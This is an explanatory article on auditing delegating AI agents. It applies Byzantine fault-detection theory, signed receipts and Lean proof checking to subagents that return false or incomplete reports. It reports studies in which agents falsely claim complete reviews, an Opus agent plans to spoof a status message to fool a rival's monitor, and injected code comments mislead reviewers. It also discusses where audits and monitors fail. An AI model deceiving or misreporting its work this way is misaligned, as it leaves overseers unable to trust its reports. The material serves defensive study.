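# Detecting faulty or deceptive subagents in hierarchies of delegating AI agents

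## How agents delegate work and how subagents fail

An AI agent is a large language model working in a loop. The model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out (runs a command, opens a file, searches the web), and the model reads the result before planning the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as what makes a system an agent, and calls the software that drives it the harness. Many harnesses also let an agent start other agents. A parent agent hands part of its task to another agent, called a subagent, and uses the result. The subagent may delegate further, so one request can produce a tree of agents.

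The parent then has to decide how much to trust a report on work it did not see. Researchers in distributed systems, the study of many computers cooperating over a network, faced this problem long before language models because some of their computers belonged to strangers. They developed audits and records that nobody can alter undetected, and they proved that no audit can detect certain faults. Some of these methods and results also apply to agents.

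### The delegation loop

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, delegates work. The parent calls a tool named Agent and gives it a prompt, which is normally all the parent passes down. The subagent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), which holds its own standing instructions and the project's general notes but none of the parent's conversation. It also has its own tools, which a developer can restrict so that a code reviewer, for example, can read and search files but not change them. The subagent may work through dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the parent. By default, up to three layers of subagents can sit below the main agent, and up to twenty subagents can run at once.

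Other developers use a similar loop. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes training runs that let a parent agent hand a single, clearly limited task to a child. The child works in a fresh session and returns a final report, and the parent is prompted to verify the key details before relying on them. The developers keep both sessions as training data, but they label the child's session correct whenever the parent's whole task passes its test, without grading the child's work separately.

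Agents delegate this way to save space in the parent's context. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends subagents when a single agent gets measurably worse because its context has filled up, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It also warns against overusing them, since in several companies' systems a single agent frequently did better work, often at lower cost. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the multi-agent version of a 2025 product used about 15 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat.

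Teams have since grown much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how one researcher and dozens of agents spent 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and how a later team of one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced it in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and the helpers to expect work from the lead, and gave them no other structure. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

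By Martin's figures, the 1,000 agents wrote roughly two billion tokens, about two thousand times what fits in a million-token context window. The lead could not have read all its helpers' work, even if it had done nothing else. It didn't need to, because a program graded every finished proof, but a security review has no such grader.

### Why the summary is the weak point

The parent therefore gets a summary that the subagent wrote about its own work. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade article, reports Anthropic's view that every handoff between agents is a summary that loses something. Some of that loss is intended, but the parent can't tell from the text what is missing or whether the rest is true.

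Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often such accounts are wrong. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a go/no-go check on a payments service release, and compared each agent's final response with the record of its tool calls. The files fitted into every model's context window, and nothing in the prompts pushed the agents to lie. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as read. The agent admitted the gap in only 152 of those 774 runs. It claimed a complete review in 409 and didn't mention the gap in the other 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

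A language model sorted the responses into these groups, so the split between false claims and silences has some error, but the count of unread files comes only from the tool records. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to use subagents or forbade them to. Requiring subagents raised the share of files that the agents opened, but a large majority of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading. A parent agent can also pass a bad report upwards. Anthropic acknowledges, in a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

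These models now have successors, which may behave better. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes a milder habit in the current model, which sometimes stops a long task before the work is done and ends with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. This is a nuisance, but it doesn't mislead the parent about whether the work is finished.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested a situation similar to a subagent misleading its parent. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying entirely on four scripted scouts with partly overlapping views. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that any source might be unreliable. When the scout lied at higher rates, accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, but fell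 to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. Mythos 5 coped fairly well when it had overlapping reports to compare, but a parent that sends only one subagent to do a job has no other report to check the answer against.

There is often a record that could show whether a subagent's report is true. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, but the parent agent doesn't see that file by default. The harness does give the parent some information about how the run ended. It marks the output as partial if the subagent reached its step limit, and it never delivers a technical error, such as a rate limit, as the result. Neither precaution checks whether a finished report is true.

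### A release check

Suppose a parent agent P has to find out whether a new version of some software can ship. P asks a coordinator, M, to check it. M is P's subagent and also a parent itself, because it splits the job among three further agents:

- A runs the 412 automated tests.
- B reviews the code for security flaws.
- C checks that the licences of the outside components allow the company to distribute them.

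A, B and C report to M, and M reports to P. (This makes two layers below P, one fewer than Claude Code allows by default.) Now take four separate runs, with one thing going wrong in each:

1. A reports that all 412 tests passed. It never ran them.
2. B comes across a security flaw and leaves it out of its report.
3. A runs the tests and truthfully reports "3 failed". M tells P "all passed".
4. C never replies.

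### Four causes of a bad report

The most ordinary reason a subagent returns something false or incomplete is honest error, and the parent is often partly responsible. When Anthropic built its research system, the lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each could have reported accurately on the task as it understood it. In the release check, B might read the code carefully and still not recognise a flaw.

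The second cause is tampering from outside. Somebody may alter a file or a message in transit, or use prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent will read in the hope that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker could add a comment to the source code so that B reads that the security team has already approved the module. The tampering can also affect M, because M reads B's report. Claude Code therefore scans a subagent's final message before the parent sees it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates the harness's control tags or the start of a new conversation turn, and it adds a warning before the message if it finds imitated control tags or mentions of permission settings. It never removes or rewords anything, and it doesn't stop a false "all passed" written in plain English.

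Third, the work may have gone to a different model from the one the parent expected, usually a cheaper one. This can happen without any cheating, since Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the use of faster, cheaper models among the ordinary reasons to delegate. Subagents can also inherit the model from the agent that starts them. In an example from Anthropic's current documentation, a main agent on Opus, a large model, starts a reviewer on the small model Haiku, and the reviewer's own subagents then run on Haiku by default. If an organisation's rules block the requested model, the harness picks a replacement. A warning names the replacement when the subagent is directly below the main agent in an interactive session, but the documentation does not guarantee one for deeper layers, which in the release check would be A, B and C.

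A wrong label can also mislead a parent. In one run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the experimenters swapped the model families of two subagents on the list shown to the parent. The parent, which ran on Minimax-M3, let the subagent falsely listed under its own family inspect and install a software archive. It asked nobody to verify the work and let that subagent's response determine the outcome, although the evidence contradicted the response's safety claims. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

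The last cause is deception. A report is deceptive if it leads the parent to believe something that the subagent's own information contradicts. A's report in the first run is deceptive if P believes it, because A's context contains no test results. B's report in the second run is also deceptive, even though every sentence in it may be true, because B knows of a flaw and the report leads P to believe there is none.

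This definition leaves out intent because P ships the same broken software whether the subagent meant to deceive or lost track of what it did, and because records can show what information a subagent had and what it reported. Some readers will disagree, since people usually call an agent that has lost track of its work careless rather than deceptive. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in nearly the same way, as a final response that contradicts evidence in the agent's own context. They distinguish it from hallucination, which is judged against the input or the outside world, and from experiments on strategic deception, in which researchers give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide.

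The causes overlap. An injected instruction can make B write a report that B's own information contradicts, and a cheap model probably makes more honest errors. The causes also look alike to the delegating agent. Suppose P obtains a complete log of A's tool calls that contains no test run. Together with A's report, the log proves that A departed from its assignment, but not whether A lost track of its task in a long session, obeyed an instruction planted in a comment, ran on a model too weak for the job, or set out to mislead.

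Proof of intent sometimes turns up. In another experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and at first unaware of the others. One of them, running on Opus 4.6, wrote in its reasoning that it would make its Rust version report "typescript" in a status check, so that a rival's monitoring script would identify it as the rival's own. Anyone who saw only the status message could have attributed it to a configuration mistake. Few cases include a written plan, but P doesn't need one to reject a release. The cause matters when choosing a repair, because a vague prompt and a poisoned file require different ones.

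### Byzantine faults, and two ways of dealing with them

In distributed-systems research, a Byzantine fault is one in which the faulty computer may do anything, including stopping, sending nonsense, sending two neighbours conflicting messages, or sending messages designed to make the system fail. The name comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors. The term covers all four causes because it applies regardless of motive.

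A single company often runs the whole hierarchy. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent and can reach into any part of the system. This makes records much easier to collect, because the company can have its own harness write them. But the subagents' reports can still be false, so ideas from a field concerned with strangers' computers are still relevant.

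Two tools from cryptography do much of the work. A hash function turns any piece of data, however long, into a short fingerprint. Change one character of a test log and the fingerprint comes out different, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two logs that share one. Whoever holds the old fingerprint can therefore tell whether the log has changed since. A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The sender computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature or alter the message without spoiling it. (For an agent, the harness would presumably do the signing.)

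A signature stops an agent from disowning a statement, but it doesn't make the statement true. If A falsely reports "412 passed" and signs it, P still has a falsehood. In the third run, if A had signed "3 failed", anyone could see that M's "all passed" doesn't match it, no matter who presents the signed message. Such a message is evidence in the strict sense, meaning a record that convinces a third party who trusts neither side.

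A system can mask Byzantine faults by running enough copies of the work for correct answers to outvote faulty ones, or it can let faults happen, detect them and respond. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, compares how many computers each approach needs when up to *f* of them may be faulty at once. Masking needs at least 3*f* + 1 in a practical system. Roughly, *f* may stay silent, so the system can't wait for more than 2*f* + 1 answers. Of these, *f* may be false, and the remaining *f* + 1 correct ones are just a majority. Detection needs only *f* + 1 computers, because at least one of them is correct, and one correct checker with evidence is enough to convince the others.

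For a single faulty agent, masking requires four copies of A and detection requires two. Masking also delays the answer until most of the copies have responded. With detection, one copy can answer at once and the others can check it later, when the machines are idle. Masking fails once a third of the computers are faulty, but a correct computer can detect faults no matter how many of the others are faulty.

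Haeberlen and colleagues state that detection is the weaker guarantee. It suits faults whose effects are limited or recoverable, but it can't help once a faulty computer has deleted the last copy of an important document. P can partly avoid this problem by delaying the release until the checks on A, B and C have finished. If P ships first and audits afterwards, customers' data may already have leaked by the time P has perfect evidence that B left out a flaw.

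## Deciding which faults can be detected at all

Before auditing, P needs to know which of the four bad runs an audit could catch at all. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, answered this question for computers that exchange signed messages over a network with no limit on delays. They sorted all possible faults into four classes and proved that a general detector is possible for only two of them.

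### Facts as sets of possible histories

In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's model, an execution is a complete history of what each computer received and sent, in order. Each computer sees only its own inputs and outputs, and each input or output rules out some histories. For example, when P receives a signed message from M, P can discard every history in which M never sent it. The remaining histories represent the information P has. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call such a set of histories a fact, and they combine two facts by keeping only the histories in both.

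If P can rule out every history in which A and M both behave correctly, then at least one of them is faulty. The paper gives an example in which two computers each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the total to a fourth. The fourth receives 23. Correct numbers can't add up to more than 20, so at least one of the other three computers is faulty, but the fourth can't determine which. The numbers might have been 18 and 5, or 11 and 12, or they might have been 7 and 5 and the third computer added them incorrectly.

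Correct computers can learn more by pooling what they know, but a faulty one may lie, so they accept a fact from another computer only with evidence. The paper allows only two kinds of evidence. A signed message shows that its signer sent it, and a signed message that contains an earlier message shows that its signer had received the earlier one. A file on a disk, for example, does not count, and neither does inspecting another machine.

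### The four classes

A fault in this framework has four parts: the algorithm every agent should follow, a group of correct agents who pool their evidence, a group of suspects that includes at least one faulty agent, and the execution. The same misbehaviour can therefore fall into different classes, depending on which agents pool their evidence and which agents they suspect.

The paper writes A for the algorithm and C for the correct group. Those letters already name subagents in the release check, so call them *Alg* and *K* instead. S is the group of suspects, N is the set of all agents and *e* is the execution. The remaining symbols are:

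- φ⁺(K, *e*) is everything that K's evidence shows about messages that agents did send or receive.
- φ⁻(K, *e*) is what K can infer from the absence of messages, and φ^±(K, *e*) combines it with φ⁺(K, *e*).
- π(*Alg*, Z, G) is the set of executions that fit the facts Z and in which every member of group G follows the algorithm. If it equals ∅, the empty set, no such execution exists.

| Class | In words | In notation |
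|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Everything K sees fits a history with no fault at all | π(*Alg*, φ^±(K, *e*), N) ≠ ∅ |
| Ambiguous | Somebody must be faulty, but all the suspects could still be correct | π(*Alg*, φ^±(K, *e*), N) = ∅ and π(*Alg*, φ^±(K, *e*), K ∪ S) ≠ ∅ |
| Omission | A suspect must be faulty, but only a missing message shows it | π(*Alg*, φ^±(K, *e*), K ∪ S) = ∅ and π(*Alg*, φ⁺(K, *e*), K ∪ S) ≠ ∅ |
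| Commission | The messages that exist are enough to show that a suspect is faulty | π(*Alg*, φ⁺(K, *e*), K ∪ S) = ∅ |

The paper's first theorem is that every fault belongs to exactly one class. The class depends on which of three questions, taken in order, is the first to get a "yes": whether everybody could be correct, whether the suspects could be correct, and whether the suspects could be correct if K ignored all silences. If all three answers are "no", the fault is a commission fault.

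A commission fault can consist of several individually harmless messages. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a server with ten units of storage that grants eight to one client and five to another. Each client sees a proper reply, so they can discover the fault only by comparing the two.

### The release check, fault by fault

If the harness signs every agent's messages, the four runs fall into the four classes, though two of them depend on what reaches P.

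B's silence about the security flaw is a non-observable fault. Even a careful reviewer can miss a flaw, so B's report is consistent with B never having noticed it. A second reviewer finding the flaw doesn't make the fault observable, because this shows that B's report was incomplete, not that B knew about the flaw. But if the harness saves B's working notes and they describe the flaw, the fault becomes one of commission, because no correct reviewer would produce both those notes and that report. P could also require B to attach the complete output of a scanning program. Anyone could then rerun the scanner and see if B had deleted a line.

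A's invented test result is an ambiguous fault, provided that the tests give the same result on any machine and that at least one of them would have failed. P receives only M's summary, "all passed". If P reruns the failing test, it knows that somebody is faulty, but A may have made up the result or M may have altered an honest one. With A as the only suspect, the fault is ambiguous. With A and M both under suspicion it becomes a commission fault, which P can detect but can't pin on either of them. (If all 412 tests would have passed anyway, A sent exactly what a correct agent would have sent, and the messages contain no trace of the lie.)

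P can do better by requiring a receipt from the program that runs the tests. The program uses its own key to sign a statement of which version it tested and how many tests passed, and P's rules make any report without this receipt invalid. A can't forge the receipt. If A signs "412 passed" without one, the signed report itself proves a commission fault, whatever the tests would have shown, and P doesn't have to rerun them.

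M's false summary in the third run is a commission fault as long as A, which is correct, gives P a copy of its signed "3 failed" to compare with M's signed "all passed". If P doesn't get that copy, it sees exactly what it saw in the first run. Without signatures, M could claim that A had reported "all passed", and P would see two agents accusing each other.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same difficulty with language-model agents that pass a task along a chain. Their auditor reads a trace of signed messages and lists every agent that could be responsible for a violation. It can list a single agent when the violation is in a message that the agent signed. For example, two different messages for the same step, both validly signed, prove that the signer equivocated, meaning it told different parties inconsistent things.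 But when one agent rejects another's message because of a bad signature, the auditor has to list both, since the sender may have sent a bad message or the receiver may be accusing it falsely.

C's failure to reply is an omission fault. Nothing that C sent is wrong, and the reply may still arrive, so P can suspect C but cannot prove a fault. P also needs to know that C received the work, because M may never have passed it on. In the scheme of Laws and colleagues, a missed deadline implicates both ends of the last recorded handoff, which here would be M and C. A signed acknowledgement from C would show that M passed on the assignment.

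Time limits also help detect omissions. *GeoShield* (2025), a fault-detection system for machinery that has to react in real time, treats any message that misses its deadline as an omission fault. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov agree that if delays have a known upper limit, correct computers can establish an omission in finite time and suspect the faulty computer permanently. P could also have the harness sign a statement that C's process ended without a final message. This would give positive evidence of the silence, so anyone who trusts the harness could treat the fault as one of commission.

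### Why two of the classes are out of reach

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define a detector as software that is added to every agent, leaves the agents' ordinary work unchanged, and keeps issuing lists of agents it flags as faulty. It must meet two conditions. Completeness requires that after any fault in the class, from some point on, every list issued by at least one correct agent includes at least one suspect. Accuracy requires that no correct agent stays on another correct agent's lists forever.

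They prove that no detector can meet both conditions for a class that contains any non-observable or ambiguous fault. For omission and commission faults taken together, a detector can meet both conditions and also ensure that all correct agents eventually identify the same culprits.

The second run of the release check illustrates the impossibility proof, which compares two executions. B reads the code and reports nothing in both, but it notices the flaw only in the bad execution. P receives the same messages in the same order both times. Questioning B further doesn't help P, because in the bad execution B answers every question as it would have in the good one, and every agent outside the correct group colludes to keep the answers consistent. Network delays can be as long as this requires.

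Since the detector is deterministic and has the same inputs in both executions, it issues the same lists in both. If it is complete, it must eventually keep B on the list permanently in the bad execution. It then does the same in the good execution, where accuracy requires it to keep issuing lists without B, so it cannot be both complete and accurate.

The proof for ambiguous faults has the same form. As long as P receives only M's "all passed", it cannot distinguish the first run from the third. A detector that permanently accuses A in the first run, where A lied, therefore also accuses A in the third, where A told the truth.

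Ordinary logs can be ambiguous in much the same way without anyone lying. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) considers one agent working on two delegated jobs at once, with a log of six actions in shared documents and chat channels. The log is accurate, but it fits at least two ways of dividing the actions between the jobs, and nobody can tell afterwards which is right. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that records which delegation each action belongs to when the action happens.

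These theorems rule out guaranteed detection, but questioning B may still be useful, because the proof assumes that B imitates a correct agent perfectly and a real model may not manage that. A method that catches B nine times in ten could be worth using, but P would have to accept that it will miss some faults, wrongly accuse some correct agents, or both.

Du and Chen (2026) prove a related limit in *Audita*, an audit system for teams of language-model agents and robots. Suppose an auditor judges an agent only by the agent's own verified messages and the inputs it acted on. The auditor's standard is sound if it passes every agent that did its duty, and complete if it catches every wrong output that caused the harm. If agents can make honest mistakes while doing their duty, no standard can be both sound and complete. For B, a rule strict enough to condemn every missed flaw will also condemn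 a reviewer that did everything P asked.

The proof for the detectable classes describes a working detector. For commission faults, every correct agent forwards each message it receives to a fixed group of checkers, along with the full history of its own steps. Signing a message therefore commits an agent to a history. The checkers look for a history that breaks the algorithm, or for two histories from the same agent where neither is a continuation of the other. One or two messages are enough to prove the fault to everyone else. Omission faults take more messages, because a checker must also deliver the original message to be sure that the silent agent could have received it.

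### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview, which predates the theorems by two years, is a practical system built on the same idea. Each computer keeps a log of its messages, and a few other computers, its witnesses, audit that log. In a check called replay, a witness runs the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software and compares the outputs with the recorded ones. Witnesses mark a computer as suspected while an answer from it is overdue, and permanently mark it as exposed once there is proof against it.

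PeerReview's completeness guarantee has two parts. If a computer never acknowledges a message from a correct computer, every correct computer eventually suspects it forever. If a computer breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct one, every correct computer eventually exposes, or suspects forever, at least one faulty accomplice. An accomplice is a computer whose messages pass on the effects of the fault, so the computer that is caught may not be the one that started it. The accuracy guarantee is that no correct computer ever exposes another correct one or suspects it forever.

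"Eventually" sets no time limit, so P can't count on a verdict before tonight's release. The guarantees also depend on six assumptions:

1. The software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
2. A message between correct computers arrives in the end if the sender retries often enough.
3. Nobody can find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint, or work backwards from a fingerprint to the data.
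4. Each computer has a signing key tied to a unique identity, and nobody can forge a correct computer's signature.
5. Every computer has a reference copy of the software that the others should be running, and can start it from a saved state.
6. Among each computer and its witnesses, at least one is correct.

Even when all six hold, PeerReview can't check what a computer reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replay confirms that the station's software handled the reading "gale" properly, but detecting the false report requires another station nearby or a satellite image. A subagent that misquotes a web page poses the same problem if nobody else saved the page.

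PeerReview also detects only violations of the protocol as written. If a shared storage system lets members offer zero space, a member who offers none has broken no rule. Likewise, if P asks B to report "any flaws you consider serious", B can omit almost anything without violating its assignment.

Finally, PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correct computer. Its designers chose not to assume a trusted probe on every machine, so the system can use only the messages that correct computers send and receive. They argue that a fault no correct computer can observe matters little in practice, because the faulty computers are behaving as if they were correct. *GeoShield* makes the same argument about a compromised machine that behaves exactly like a correct one.

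That is reasonable for a storage network, where the messages are the service, but not for the release check. B's report looks like one from a correct reviewer, and P ships the flaw to customers because of it. Neither argument covers this harm, because it happens outside the messages.

### Which assumptions survive with language models

Eventual delivery is the easiest assumption to keep because one harness often carries all the messages and can retry them. But delivering a file to an agent doesn't mean the agent used it, as the unread files in Smyth and colleagues' reviews showed. The cryptography also works as before if the harness holds the keys. However, a subagent can receive a different model without its parent's knowledge, so a key may identify a place in the tree rather than a particular model.

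Most subagents in use aren't deterministic, so a witness that gets a different answer when it replays a run hasn't proved a fault. Du and Chen can repeat a run exactly only with fixed model weights, deterministic serving and a controlled environment. With a model hosted by somebody else, they get only statistical support.

The reference copy is a harder problem because a second copy of B's model, though easy to obtain, doesn't define a correct security review.

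P's instructions are in ordinary English, and two competent reviewers could follow them and still send different reports. The verdict can depend on which standard is used. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the rules defining each agent's duties, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts flipped.

If P checks less, it needs less of a reference copy. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) notes that detecting every departure from an algorithm can take a lot of resources, and proposes looking only for those that violate the problem's specification. P can specify precisely that each component's licence must permit distribution, and it probably doesn't care in what order C reads the licences.

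The last assumption, that each agent and its witnesses include at least one correct party, is much more demanding for a language model than for a PeerReview witness. A PeerReview witness has to be honest and run a program. A model that audits B's review also has to recognise the flaw, and it may have the same blind spot as B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that pairs of reviewers found. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models. These figures measure shared findings, not shared misses, but they suggest that a different model adds somewhat more than a second run of the same one.

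Adding auditors doesn't help detect faults that all of them miss. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this using γ, the share of faults missed by every auditor built on the same base as the audited agent, and *q*, each such auditor's chance of missing any other fault. With *k* such auditors, a fault escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*. If γ is 5% and *q* is 30%, one auditor misses about a third of the faults and three together miss about 8%, but adding more can't bring the share below 5%. Agreement among the auditors doesn't reveal the problem either, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a shared error that is internally consistent leaves no contradiction to find.

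### Evidence other than messages

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov caution that their results may not apply where agents can obtain evidence of more than the messages sent and received. Such evidence is often available in a hierarchy of subagents, because the harness executes the tool calls and can act as a trusted probe, which PeerReview did not use.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to A's false report in *Hearsay*. They altered a harness so that it changed a failing test's output into a pass before the output reached the model or the harness's own record. The model itself was deceived, and its messages were consistent with a run that had no fault. A separate process logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. That log revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, and it produced no alarms in 14 control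 runs.

The separate process matters because a harness can also write a false record, and P's extra evidence is only as reliable as whatever recorded it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. When they made one harness omit or invent messages in 28 runs, its chain of fingerprints still passed verification every time.

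A harness can also act before the damage is done. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action before it runs, and keeping a tamper-evident record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. If B tries to send the source code to an outside address, the harness can stop the call without waiting for it to affect a correct agent.

None of this helps if B noticed the flaw but neither wrote about it nor acted on it. B's tool records would then match those of a reviewer who read the file and missed the flaw. Any difference would be in B's reasoning or internal activity, which P would need some way to read.

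## Giving out work in a form that can be checked

A fault is a departure from an assignment, so an agent with a vague assignment can do almost anything without committing one. Haeberlen and colleagues call this the difference between the letter and the spirit of a protocol. Their toy protocol for lending out storage can leave computers waiting for each other forever, and an audit would find no fault because every computer is following the rules. If the designers change the rules so that computers following them never get stuck, a standstill means some computer broke a rule, and an audit can identify which one. Likewise, a storage network can catch members who offer no space once its protocol sets a minimum contribution.

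Prompts work the same way. Suppose P asks B to "check that this release is secure", and B opens two of the sixty source files and replies "I found no serious problems". P never said which files to read, what counted as serious or what the report had to contain, so B has broken no instruction. If P had told B to open all sixty files, the record of B's tool calls would prove that B was at fault.

*AIProver* (2026) uses a more exact prompt. Its agents translate mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The prompt forbids them to weaken a theorem, add hypotheses that make it trivial, or replace it with something easier. If the prompt said only "formalize this theorem," an agent could defend any of these as a reasonable reading. The drawback of this exactness is that a mathematically equivalent answer can count as wrong. Where Lean's library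 has a name for a notion, the prompt requires agents to use that name rather than spell the notion out.

### Checking the result or the conduct

P can check what a subagent produced, or how it went about the work. If a subagent reports that 8,633 = 89 × 97, P can multiply the two numbers without trusting the subagent or knowing how it found them. When checking a result takes this much less work than producing it, few methods are better, because the check catches a wrong answer whatever its cause.

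A conduct check compares the subagent's steps with those the assignment called for. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* notes that this can take a great deal of resources, but sometimes the steps are what the parent wants. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) concerns agents that have to translate Euclid's own proofs into Lean. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so it accepts a valid argument from symmetry that reconstructs none of Euclid's steps. Lean can confirm that the proof is sound, but human experts have to judge whether each step is faithful to Euclid.

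### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a result check can work even on a very large project. Anthropic reports that its agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens, and that the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. About 7% of the substantive lines came from early attempts that failed because the agents lost track of the project. Lean accepts or rejects the finished proof regardless of this history.

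In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was already working on his own computer-checked proof, describes rerunning the check. On a machine with 96 processor cores, compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. This takes a lot of computing but is far less work than reading the proof's 13 million lines.

Some checks give more assurance than others. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out several levels of checking. The lowest is two blue ticks in the editor, which show that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, has accepted the theorem. A further command lists the axioms the theorem depends on, which exposes gaps in earlier theorems. The Reference recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious, among which it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.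 A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proposed proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves that statement. The tool's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows the whole assignment as a short file naming the theorem and the permitted axioms.

A bogus proof can easily pass the lowest level of checking. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made two parts of Lean give different answers about whether a piece of text was empty. This produced a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the editor showed blue ticks beside a "proof" of Fermat's theorem a few lines long. The list of axioms revealed the problem because it included an extra one that meant trusting Lean's compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only the three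 standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's.

No level of checking protects a parent that accepts the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The theorem needs one point *x* that is at least as high as every other:

∃*x* ∀*y* *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

If an agent swaps the first two symbols, the statement becomes

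∀*y* ∃*x* *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

This means only that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. An agent could prove it correctly and report that it had finished.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measures how often agents get the statement wrong. An agent running on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements came from seeing Lean's feedback, but nearly half of that gain failed the faithfulness test. Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that Lean had accepted,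 but a review by other models found real errors in only four of them.

For Fermat's theorem the risk is small because the statement fits on a few lines that anyone who knows some Lean can read. In the later run with 1,000 agents, Martin and colleagues also fixed 60 statements and their definitions in advance, so the helpers could choose only how to prove them. The thousands of intermediate theorems in the first proof were not fixed in this way. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared some of them with the papers they follow. The Lean version of "modular", a central notion in the proof, requires certain coefficients to agree, whereas the paper defines it geometrically, and Asher found no theorem in the code that connects the two definitions. Asher did not establish a mathematical error, and Fermat's theorem is proved whether or not the definitions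 agree. But anyone who wanted to reuse the intermediate result would have to check what it states.

### A compiler tested against GCC

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so its developers test it on examples. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

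Carlini found that the check had to be nearly perfect, since otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem". When the agents worked on compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it failed, the program gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. This let different agents work on bugs in different files.

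The test suites still missed many bugs. Regehr (2026), whose research group built the random C program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites a trial in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr had another AI agent fix 11 bugs, after which about 200,000 programs from each generator revealed no more. This implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 67,000 for each generator, but only for the kind of program it writes. Regehr has no doubt that bugs remain in parts of the language that neither generator covers.

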